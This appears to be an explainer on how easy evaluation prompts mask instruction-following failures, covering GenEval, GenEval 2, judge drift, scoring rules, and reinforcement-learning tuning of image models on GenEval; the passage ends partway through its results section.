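# How easy evaluation prompts hide instruction-following failures in aligned generative models

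## What is being measured, and how easy prompts distort it

Instruction following is a generative model's ability to produce what a prompt asks for. An image model, which turns a written description into a picture, has to draw the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. A language model has to answer the question and meet any conditions attached to it, such as a word limit or a layout. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether each output meets its prompt. Developers use benchmark scores to rank models and to check whether tuning (further training after a model has acquired its basic skills) has improved a model.

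Both uses depend on the choice of prompts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexIF* that most tasks in existing language benchmarks carry one or two conditions, while real requests often combine several. A model may do very well with one condition at a time and badly with eight together. An improvement on easy prompts may be larger, smaller or absent on hard ones.

### Easy and hard prompts

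"A photo of two backpacks" is a prompt from GenEval, a widely used benchmark for image models. It sets two requirements, a requirement being one separately checkable thing: the picture must show backpacks, and there must be two of them. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, a harder successor, ask for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Those twelve words set ten requirements:

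- three objects (flamingos, a sheep, croissants)
- two counts (seven, five)
- three attributes (purple, green, metal)
- two relations (playing with, behind)

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark for language models built from conditions a short program can check. One easy prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit. The sample answer is under a dozen words long, so a model would have to write far more than the question needs to fail, and an answer with the wrong builder would pass.

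Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, give a harder one. The task is a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and the post must

- contain exactly two bullet points
- use the letter m at least six times
- contain at least two placeholders in square brackets
- run to at least 400 words
- avoid the words "reason" and "review"

None of these requirements is difficult alone. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a post with at least four bullet points, so it failed the whole prompt regardless of how well it met the other four.

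The number of requirements in a prompt depends partly on how they are counted. Kamath and colleagues do not count the "a" in "a green sheep", even though it implies one sheep, and the IFEval program ignores the name, location and year. It is therefore safer to compare counts within one benchmark than across benchmarks.

### Preference tuning and reward tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on people's choices between two outputs, or on a second model's predictions of those choices. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model called the reference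 model.

DPO gives every answer an implicit score, β × log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference model), where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other, and training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order count for more. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to imitate human judgment and then ran reinforcement learning against it, but DPO needs neither step.

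A person comparing two outputs judges each one as a whole. Someone who picks the prettier of two flamingo pictures pushes the model towards making prettier pictures, even if the rejected picture had the right number of flamingos.

Reward tuning instead uses a computed score and trains by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train a language model on mathematics. The model generates a group of outputs for each prompt (64 in that work), and the scorer rates each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, with a penalty for drifting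 from the reference model.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the ice-rink question, and a program awards 1 to each answer within the word limit and 0 to any other. If six answers pass, the average is 0.75, and each passing answer gets +0.58 while each failing answer gets −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tuned language models in roughly this way in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using constraint-checking programs to supply the reward. The reward covers only what the program checks, so a model tuned on word limits may not get better at anything else.

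### Two scores

The per-requirement score is the share of all requirements, across all prompts, that a model's outputs satisfy. The whole-prompt score is the share of prompts for which the output satisfies every requirement. Zhou and colleagues call these instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while Kamath and colleagues call them atom-level and prompt-level scores, using "atom" to mean a requirement.

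The per-requirement and whole-prompt scores are the same on a prompt with one requirement, but they can differ a good deal on prompts with more. Suppose a model answers four prompts with five requirements each, and satisfies 5, 4, 4 and 3 of them. It has met 16 of the 20 requirements, so its per-requirement score is 80%. It got only one of the four prompts entirely right, so its whole-prompt score is 25%. If all four misses had been on a single prompt, the whole-prompt score would have been 75%.

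The score that matters depends on the use. A picture with six flamingos instead of seven may still be fine for a greeting card, but a data file that breaks one formatting rule may be useless to the program that reads it.

### How a gain changes size with the number of requirements

In the simplest model of how the two scores are related, a generative model meets each of k requirements independently and with the same probability p. The whole-prompt score is then p^k. The table applies this rule to three improvements in p.

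| Improvement in p | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 50% → 60% (+10) | 3.1% → 7.8% (+4.7) | 0.1% → 0.6% (+0.5) |
| 0.80 → 0.90 | 80% → 90% (+10) | 32.8% → 59.0% (+26.3) | 10.7% → 34.9% (+24.1) |
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 98% → 99% (+1) | 90.4% → 95.1% (+4.7) | 81.7% → 90.4% (+8.7) |

A ten-point improvement on single requirements raises the score on five-requirement prompts by 26 points for a model that starts at 0.80, but by under 5 points for a model that starts at 0.50. The improvement is the same in both rows and applies equally to every requirement.

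A small rise in p raises p^k by k × p^(k−1) times as much. Hard prompts therefore magnify a uniform gain when p is greater than k^(−1/(k−1)) and shrink it when p is lower. This threshold is 0.50 for two requirements, about 0.67 for five and about 0.77 for ten. The formula is exact only for small gains. A 10-point improvement from 0.60 to 0.70, which straddles the threshold for five requirements, becomes a gain of 9.0 points. Magnification also doesn't keep growing as prompts get harder. For the model that moves from 0.80 to 0.90, the gain peaks at 26.9 points with six requirements and falls to about 4 points with thirty.

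A small gain on hard prompts is ambiguous. For example, two models could each gain ten points on an easy test with one requirement per prompt. On a hard test with five requirements per prompt, model A rises from 32.8% to 37.1% and model B from 3.1% to 7.8%, a gain of 4 to 5 points for each. Under the p^k rule, A's success rate per requirement on the hard test rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, so most of its improvement failed to carry over. B's rose from 0.50 to 0.60, so its improvement carried over in full, but the model is still weak. The per-requirement score on the hard test distinguishes these cases, which is a good reason to report it alongside the whole-prompt score.

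### How well the model fits real failures

Real failures need not be independent. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives bounds that hold without independence for a model that must recall several facts correctly at once, and the same reasoning applies to requirements. The whole-prompt score cannot exceed the success rate on the hardest single requirement. It also cannot fall below zero or 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, whichever is larger. With five requirements at 90% each, the whole-prompt score can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and independence gives 59%. With ten, the range is 0% to 90%. The per-requirement score alone therefore constrains the whole-prompt score only loosely, and experiments must measure how failures occur together.

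Harada and colleagues tested the product rule on six language models. When they multiplied the success rates of individual instructions, each measured alone, their predictions for ten-instruction prompts missed the true whole-prompt score by 34 points on average. When they used success rates measured with the other nine instructions present, the average error fell to 2 points. GPT-4o, for example, followed 94% of instructions given singly but 85% of those given in tens. The first rate predicts a whole-prompt score of 54% and the second predicts 20%, while the measured score was 21%. The product rule works, but p falls as instructions are added, so an estimate of p from an easy test will be too high.

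In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how strongly failing one constraint correlates with failing another. Across 15 language models and 601 pairs of constraint types, the average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together. The notable exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that involves the sentence count.

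Xu and colleagues' results fit independence much less well. Most of the 14 models they tested met a single constraint between 16% and 41% of the time, and with three constraints the rate fell to about a third of that. Under independence, it would have fallen to 17% of the single-constraint rate or lower. One possible explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. If a model meets each requirement with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, its per-requirement score is 50%, and p^k predicts 12.5% for three requirements. The true whole-prompt score is 36.5%, nearly all of it from the easy half. The p^k rule is best treated as a baseline for how much requirement count alone would change a score, and a large departure from it needs further explanation.

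### Level and gain

An easy test can overstate a model's level, if the score is higher than the model would earn on the prompts people care about. It can also overstate a gain, if tuning raised the test score by more than it raised performance on those prompts. Either error can occur without the other. The model that moves from 0.80 to 0.90 finishes at 90% on single requirements but at 35% on prompts with ten, so the easy test overstates its level. The same test understates its gain, which is 10 points on single requirements and 24 on prompts with ten. A test can overstate a gain when a developer tunes a model on word limits and then tests it on word limits. The score goes up, but performance on prompts about tone or layout may not improve.

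A test is saturated when good models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturated tests are especially likely to understate gains, because a model at 98% can gain at most 2 points, however much it improves. In the last row of the table, one point on the easy test corresponds to 8.7 points on prompts with ten requirements.

Sampling noise can also hide improvement on an easy test. On a test with 541 prompts, the size of IFEval, a rise from 98% to 99% is about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Chance could easily produce a rise that small, while a rise from 81.7% to 90.4% is more than four standard errors. A developer with only the easy test might well conclude that the tuning had no effect.

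### Three ways to compare gains

Whether a gain "carried over" from an easy test to a hard one also depends on how the gain is calculated. The gain in points is the final score minus the starting score. The relative increase is that gain divided by the starting score. The share of errors removed is the gain divided by 100% minus the starting score. Here are all three for one model, using invented scores from before and after tuning.

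| Measure | Easy test, 80% → 90% | Hard test, 20% → 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 8 |
| Relative increase | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 10% |

The gain in points is slightly larger on the easy test. The relative increase is more than three times as large on the hard test, but the share of errors removed there is only a fifth as large. Someone could therefore cite the 40% relative increase on the hard test as evidence that the tuning generalized, or the 10% reduction in errors as evidence that it didn't.

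These disagreements follow from how the measures are defined. Under the p^k rule, the uniform improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 is a relative increase of 12.5% with one requirement, 80% with five and 225% with ten, while the share of errors removed falls from 50% to 39% to 27%. For any uniform improvement, at any starting strength, the relative increase always grows and the share of errors removed always shrinks as requirements are added. A large relative increase on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that tuning worked especially well there, and a small share of errors removed is weak evidence that it worked badly. The gain in points can grow or shrink as requirements are added, depending on which side of the threshold the model is on. If a source gives the starting and final scores, a reader can calculate all three measures.

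### Three sources of difficulty

A prompt may be hard because it is long, sets many requirements, or sets unfamiliar ones. These properties often, but not always, occur together.

A prompt can get longer without adding scored requirements. Kamath and colleagues give an expanded, paragraph-long version of the two-backpacks prompt, with details such as zips, straps and soft lighting. Some image models do better with detailed prompts, but the judge still compares the picture with the original request, so there are still only two scored requirements. The ice-rink question is longer than the flamingo prompt (about twenty words against twelve) but has one scored requirement rather than ten.

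A requirement is unfamiliar when a model has rarely been given others of its type, especially during tuning. Word limits and bullet points are common. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new constraint types for language models, including an instruction to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The ratio instruction is a single short requirement that a program can check, but few models will have had practice with it.

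In the p^k rule, adding requirements raises k, and unfamiliarity lowers p. Length has no fixed effect, because extra words might lower p by making a requirement easier to miss or raise it by spelling out what the picture should contain.

Familiar requirements differ in difficulty too. Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time, all of familiar types. It wrapped its reply in quotation marks every time, but used a specified character the required number of times in only 62% of cases. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints as well as new ones, so a lower score on their prompts could reflect difficulty or novelty. Similarly, a model may fail the flamingo prompt because it lost track of ten requirements or because its training data had no metal croissants. Harada and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the same task, such as the sleep post,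 while varying the number of instructions from one to ten.

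## Image models on GenEval and GenEval 2

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the source of the two-backpacks prompt, filled templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions to make 553 prompts in six categories. The last column of this table counts requirements by the rules of GenEval 2.

| Category | Prompts | Template | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] | 1 |
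| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a [object] and a [object] | 2 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [two, three or four] [object]s | 2 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a [colour] [object] | 2 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a [object] [above, below, left of or right of] a [object] | 3 |
| Colour attribution | 100 | a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object] | 4 |

No GenEval prompt names more than two kinds of object, and the average prompt sets 2.4 requirements. The object names come from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs labeled with 80 types of object. Most of the best object detectors had trained on COCO, so they could recognize any object a prompt might name.

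GenEval scores pictures automatically. A detector called Mask2Former finds and outlines the objects, and a program checks that the right ones are present, counts them, or compares the positions of their centres. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to choose the best-fitting colour from a list. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement, so GenEval gives a whole-prompt score. The overall score is the average of the six category scores.

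In 2023 this judge was almost as reliable as a person. Ghosh and colleagues paid annotators to assess 1,200 pictures, two-thirds of them from image models and the rest from a search of existing images. The judge agreed with the annotators on 83% of the pictures, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88%. The test was also hard for models at the time. The best model, IF-XL, scored 61% overall, and no model scored above 15% on position or 35% on colour attribution.

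### The audit of December 2025

Image models then improved a lot, but the detector and CLIP stayed the same. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported an audit of eight models using 23,226 human annotations. Three people looked at each picture, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The annotators answered a separate question about picture quality so that they wouldn't mark a badly drawn dog as a missing one. The researchers also had people judge all eight models on GenEval 2. This table gives both sets of results, in per cent, for prompts in their original short form.

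| Model (release) | GenEval, automatic judge | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, people, per requirement | GenEval 2, people, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium (2024) | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large (2024) | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
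| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Bagel (2025) | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

The automatic judge gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, which seems to leave about 25 points to gain, but people gave it 93.1%, which leaves about 7. When a language model first expanded the prompts with more detail, people scored FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini between 94.8% and 96.7%. GenEval was saturated, but the judge's errors had hidden it. Kamath and colleagues date the saturation to more than a year before their audit, because FLUX.1-dev was released in August 2024 and scores 95.3% with expanded prompts. It scores only 73.1% with the original prompts, so the date depends on which prompts a developer uses.

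The judge's errors had also become one-sided. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, its score was within 3 points of the human score, so wrong passes and wrong failures roughly cancelled out. For Gemini, wrong failures exceeded wrong passes by 17.7 points, so the judge must have failed at least 19% of the pictures that people accepted. At that rate, even a perfect model could score no more than about 81%. For Qwen-Image, the minimum is 12%, so the judge scored it 6 points above Gemini, while people scored it slightly below.

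Kamath and colleagues trace many of these errors to the detector's training on COCO photographs. Bagel, for example, correctly drew a toothbrush in the air above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms or people's hands, while birds are often in the sky. As image models became better at drawing unusual scenes, their pictures became less like the detector's training photographs. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift.

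Drift distorted the measured gains between models as well as their individual scores. From Stable Diffusion 3.5 large to Gemini, scores rose by 5.8 points according to the automatic judge and by 16.1 points according to people. Papers commonly report GenEval gains of 2 or 3 points over earlier models, much less than the judge's error on a single recent model.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports an audit that supports the same conclusion. The paper ran GenEval on a system that generates a picture, checks it and corrects it. The official judge failed 227 pictures. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rechecked these and judged that 190 (84%) met their prompts, including all 16 failures in the two-object category and 75 of the 90 in colour attribution. The category scores imply a total of 2,212 pictures, so accepting GPT-5.5's verdicts would raise the system's overall score from 90.0% to about 98%.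 This is an upper estimate because the audit did not recheck the pictures that the judge had passed, some of which may have been wrong. Another limitation is that a model did the rechecking, not people.

### Harder prompts

A better judge alone would not have fixed GenEval, because its prompts had become too easy. GenEval 2 has 800 new prompts, 100 for each number of requirements from 3 to 10. They draw on 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 colours, materials and patterns, counts from two to seven, six spatial relations, and three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over"). Templates combine these at random, except that the verbs only link animals. Many prompts therefore describe scenes that nobody has photographed, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

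In the human study, annotators checked each requirement separately on 400 images per model. One person judged each image, because three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of cases in a pilot. Gemini met 84.4% of requirements but met every requirement for only 31.0% of prompts. Qwen-Image met 82.0% of requirements and met every requirement for 26.8% of prompts.

Most of the fall from 93.1% to 31.0% comes from a lower success rate per requirement, and only a small part comes from the number of requirements. Under the p^k rule, Gemini's human score on GenEval corresponds to a success rate of about 97% per requirement. At that rate, it would have satisfied 82% of GenEval 2 prompts. It would also have satisfied 91% of the prompts with three requirements, but it satisfied only 58% of them. This table shows which kinds of requirement the models met, again as judged by people in December 2025.

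| Requirement | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image | Average of these two, Bagel and FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.0% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Attribute | 91.4% | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Verb | 86.7% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Count | 70.1% | 70.3% | 62.9% |
| Spatial relation | 70.2% | 60.2% | 54.5% |

The models nearly always drew the right objects but failed on their number, positions and interactions. In many of the attribute errors, a model gave the right colour or material to the wrong object. GenEval also tests counting and position, but its counts stop at four, its positions involve only two objects, and its prompts contain no verbs.

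The two tests also rank improvements differently. From Stable Diffusion XL to Stable Diffusion 3.5 large, human scores rose by 20.4 points on GenEval but by 10.0 on GenEval 2. From Bagel to Gemini, they rose by 5.4 points on GenEval and 15.0 on GenEval 2. The p^k rule predicts this kind of reversal, because hard prompts shrink the gains of weak models and magnify those of strong ones. Someone who followed only GenEval in 2025 would have thought progress was slowing, even with perfect human judges.

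### Testing the p^k rule

Whole-prompt scores fall steeply as the number of requirements grows. The table compares the human scores from December 2025 with the p^k prediction for three models, where p is each model's overall per-requirement score. All figures are percentages.

| Requirements | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, measured | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 31.0 |
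| Gemini, predicted (p = 0.844) | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-Image, measured | 58 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen-Image, predicted (p = 0.820) | 55 | 45 | 37 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 30.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, measured | 48 | 28 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, predicted (p = 0.670) | 30 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10.9 |

The rule is less accurate than its predicted averages suggest, although they are within 5 points of the measured ones. For Gemini, it works well up to six requirements, predicting an average of 47% when the measured average is 48.5%. From seven to ten requirements, it predicts 24%, but the measured average is 13.5%. Each value comes from only 50 pictures, so single values are noisy, but the gap from seven to ten requirements is about 3.5 standard errors.

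Long prompts contain more of the difficult requirements, but this isn't enough to account for the shortfall. A prompt with ten requirements has to include at least two counts and at least one relation. Gemini's measured score was 4%, whereas multiplying its success rates for the separate skills gives about 22% for the prompt with flamingos, a sheep and croissants, and at least about 14% for any other mix of ten requirements that the templates allow.

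A more likely explanation is that each requirement becomes harder to meet as the picture has to satisfy more of them. For example, seven flamingos are easier to draw correctly in an empty field than next to a sheep and five croissants. Harada and colleagues found the same effect in language models. The FLUX.1-dev results also fit this explanation, because a single average rate underestimates its scores on short prompts and overestimates them on long ones, where it scored zero. GenEval 2 cannot show whether the difficulty comes from more requirements or more kinds of object, because a prompt with two kinds of object can hold at most seven requirements, and every longer prompt needs a third kind.

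### Soft-TIFA

Human annotation is too expensive for routine use, so Kamath and colleagues also designed an automatic judge, Soft-TIFA. It adapts TIFA, an earlier method in which a language model turns a prompt into questions and a second model answers them from the image. Soft-TIFA instead uses templates to write one question for each requirement, so it covers them all. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the seven questions include how many bicycles there are, what colour they are and whether they are in front of the cows. Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images and text, assigns a probability to the correct answer to each question.

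There are two ways to combine these probabilities into a score for a picture with k requirements:

- The arithmetic mean, (p₁ + … + p_k) ÷ k, estimates the per-requirement score.
- The geometric mean, (p₁ × … × p_k)^(1/k), stands in for the whole-prompt score, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply.

FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows. Qwen3-VL gave the two correct counts probabilities below one in ten million and gave the other five answers 0.99 each. The arithmetic mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, close to the fraction of requirements the picture met (five of seven), and the geometric mean is 0.01.

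Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 50%. The geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 91.6% for TIFA and 92.4% for VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into one yes-or-no question.

AUROC depends only on how a judge orders pictures, so a judge can do well on it and still give scores that are too high. For recent models, the arithmetic mean is close to the human per-requirement score (82.8% against 84.4% for Gemini). But Gemini's geometric mean was 44.6%, while people found 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. Part of this gap comes from taking the k-th root, where k is the number of requirements in the prompt. Suppose Qwen3-VL gives one requirement a probability of 0.01 and all the others 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.21 if the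 prompt has three requirements and 0.63 if it has ten, although a person would fail both pictures. A single failure therefore lowers the score less on longer prompts. For this reason, a geometric mean should be compared only with other geometric means, not with the share of prompts that people judged fully correct.

Soft-TIFA also underestimates how often models depict verbs correctly. Human raters judged that FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini got the verb right 65.0% of the time on average, while Soft-TIFA's average score for them was 31.4%.

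Judges of this kind can drift just as the GenEval detector did. Kamath and colleagues repeated their comparison with two older versions of the Qwen judge, from August 2024 and January 2025. With VQAScore, the judges agreed less with people on image models that came out after them. Over all eight models, the oldest judge had an AUROC of 87.0% and the newest 92.4%. With Soft-TIFA the gap was much smaller, 93.0% against 94.5%, perhaps because a short question about one object is easier to answer when the style of picture is unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period.

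The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of image model. *NegT2IBench* (October 2026), a benchmark for prompts that include negation, compares several judges on the same 600 pictures. People accepted 34.3% of the pictures, the benchmark's own detector-based judge accepted 36.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 33.5%. Another question-answering model, mPLUG, accepted only 8.8% and rejected 170 of the roughly 206 pictures that people accepted.

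### Image models in late 2026

Researchers still reported GenEval scores in late 2026, though some had changed how they measured them. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, November 2026) included both GenEval and GenEval 2 among its tests and scored them with a model that checks each picture against the prompt's requirements. *Draw and Tell* (2026), from the same month, reports gains on the 553 original GenEval prompts, with confidence intervals computed by resampling the prompts 10,000 times. These intervals reflect chance variation between prompts, but they do not show whether a judge wrongly fails correct pictures.

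On GenEval 2, the best 2026 score in *EPIC* with one image per prompt is no higher than Gemini's 2025 score. Mun and colleagues report geometric means of 42.1% for FLUX.2-dev and 34.2% for the smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B. Kamath and colleagues had reported 44.6% for Gemini and 21.1% for FLUX.1-dev. Mun and colleagues used a larger Qwen3-VL judge in at least some of their experiments, so differences of a few points between the two sources mean little. Counting was still a weakness, with FLUX.2-dev scoring 65.5%.

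Scores rise much further when a system can make several attempts at a prompt. Mun and colleagues compared four such methods, all using FLUX.2-Klein-9B and at most 32 rounds of generation or editing per prompt. T2I-Copilot uses a language model to interpret the prompt and judge the result, but it usually accepts its first picture. Best-of-32 generates 32 pictures and keeps the one that a scoring model ranks highest. RAISE, an earlier system, revises a checklist of requirements as it rewrites the prompt, generates new pictures and edits old ones. EPIC turns the prompt into a fixed list of checks, then edits the picture or starts again until every check passes. These are their 2026 scores.

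| Method | GenEval, official judge | GenEval 2, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 85.0% | 34.2% |
| T2I-Copilot | 86.0% | 36.6% |
| Best-of-32 | 96.4% | 41.6% |
| RAISE | 96.3% | 52.2% |
| EPIC | 90.0% | 71.5% |

Best-of-32 and RAISE score equally well on GenEval, and EPIC scores lower than both. On GenEval 2, EPIC leads by 19 points, and RAISE is well ahead of best-of-32. EPIC's GenEval score is low partly because the official judge rejected 190 images that GPT-5.5 accepted.

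GenEval 2, on which EPIC gained 37 points, may in turn overstate EPIC's advantage. Its templated prompts are easy to convert into checks. An audit by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that EPIC had captured every requirement in 98% of them, compared with 74% of prompts in DrawBench, a more varied set of 200. In a blind comparison of DrawBench pictures, volunteers preferred EPIC's to the plain single picture for following the prompt 54% of the time (counting ties as half), which was not a statistically significant difference.

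The newest image models do poorly on prompts with unusual requirements. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 such prompts. One requires 23 dice that add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The prompts average 199 words but only 2.2 hard questions each, so their difficulty comes more from the kind of requirement than from the number of requirements.

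The GenOlympiad judge begins with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and gives zero if the picture fails any of them. For most hard questions, it then draws boxes or lines on the picture to mark the evidence, and a program does the counting or geometry. On 117 questions that need this step, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time with the markings and 68.4% without them. The strict score is the share of prompts on which a picture passes every question. Hu and colleagues leave a prompt out of a model's score if the judge cannot locate the objects, which happens more often with weaker models.

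Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, had the highest strict score of any image model, 23.9%. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana, scored 5.5%, and Qwen-Image scored 2.2%. Human raters had scored the last two models above 92% on GenEval ten months earlier.

GenEval's official judge compresses the differences between these models and can even reverse their ranking. *Mage-Flow* (July 2026) lists GenEval scores of 0.83 for Nano Banana Pro, 0.84 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.87 for Qwen-Image. On GenOlympiad, the same three models scored 23.9%, 5.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

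GenOlympiad scores are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. They started with about 1,600 ideas, tried candidate prompts on five leading image models, and discarded those that the models handled easily. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowers the scores of those five models especially. Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4%, was one of the five, but Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 were not, so the ranking near the top is uncertain. The scores show where current models fail, but they are weak evidence of how often the models fail on everyday requests.

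OpenAI's image models have nevertheless improved with each release, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0%, 10.2% and then 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 40.5%, higher than any image model. It drew by writing code for a web page, and an automatic rater gave its pictures a lower score for attractiveness than those of GPT-Image-2.5 (4.6 against 5.5 out of 10). Much of the difficulty seems to be working out what to draw. On prompts that require a calculation, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 6.5% by itself and 55.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompt first.

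## Image models tuned by reinforcement learning on GenEval

GenEval scores images with a program, so developers can use the scores to train models as well as to test them. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that applies GRPO to image models, raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), Wang and Ying tested the same tuned model on GenEval 2, where it scored only 5.5 points higher than the untuned base model. They also found that the base model overtakes the tuned one when both can make dozens of attempts at each prompt.

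### How Flow-GRPO works

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow model, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. Let x be the unfinished picture and t its noise level, which falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished picture). At each step, the model computes a direction v from x and the prompt, and the sampler changes x by a small amount:

x ← x − vΔt

The starting noise fully determines the result. GRPO can't use steps like these, because it works by making good outputs more probable, and a step with only one possible outcome has no probability to raise. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step and compensates for it:

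x ← x − (v + σ²n ÷ 2t)Δt + σ√Δt × ε

Here ε is random noise with variance 1, σ sets its strength, and n = x + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the noise already mixed into the picture. The extra term removes about as much noise as ε adds, so the finished pictures have nearly the same distribution as before. But each step is now a draw from a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction, so its probability has a simple formula.

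Training repeats this cycle:

1. The model draws a group of images for one prompt. Wang and Ying's own run of Flow-GRPO used groups of 24, with 10 steps per image.
2. The GenEval detector rates each image.
3. GRPO compares each rating with the group's average, then makes every step of the better images more probable and every step of the worse ones less probable. A cap limits how much one update can change a step's probability.

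The training prompts come from GenEval's templates. Following Flow-GRPO, *UniRL-Zero* (2025) used 50,000 randomly generated GenEval prompts and excluded any that appear in the test. A model might therefore train on "a photo of two clocks" and be tested on "a photo of two backpacks".

Flow-GRPO tested whether the gains extended beyond the training prompts. One test asked for object classes left out of training, and another asked for five or six objects after training on counts of two to four. The tuned model beat the base model in both. But both tests kept GenEval's templates and detector, and neither added more requirements per prompt.

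Using the same detector for training and testing is also a problem because, as the audit by Kamath and colleagues showed, it wrongly fails many correct pictures. A model that scores 95% must produce pictures the detector can recognize, and learning to do so could account for some of the 32-point gain. For two related untuned models, Stable Diffusion 3 medium and 3.5 large, human raters gave scores 5.4 and 7.4 points higher than the detector's. A tuned model could gain roughly that much just by making correct pictures easier for the detector to recognize.

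### Results with one image per prompt

Wang and Ying tested Flow-GRPO and three other methods, all starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and all tuned on GenEval:

- GRPO-Guard is a version of Flow-GRPO that regulates the cap on each update, to prevent the model from over-optimizing its reward.
- DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images and trains the model by contrasting well-rated and badly rated ones. It doesn't need the probabilities of the sampling steps.
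- AWM, short for advantage weighted matching, reuses the loss from the model's original training but weights each image by how its rating compares with the group's.

The GenEval 2 scores are Soft-TIFA geometric means, not the share of images that meet every requirement. The released Flow-GRPO model's result rose from 18.0% to 23.5% with one image per prompt.

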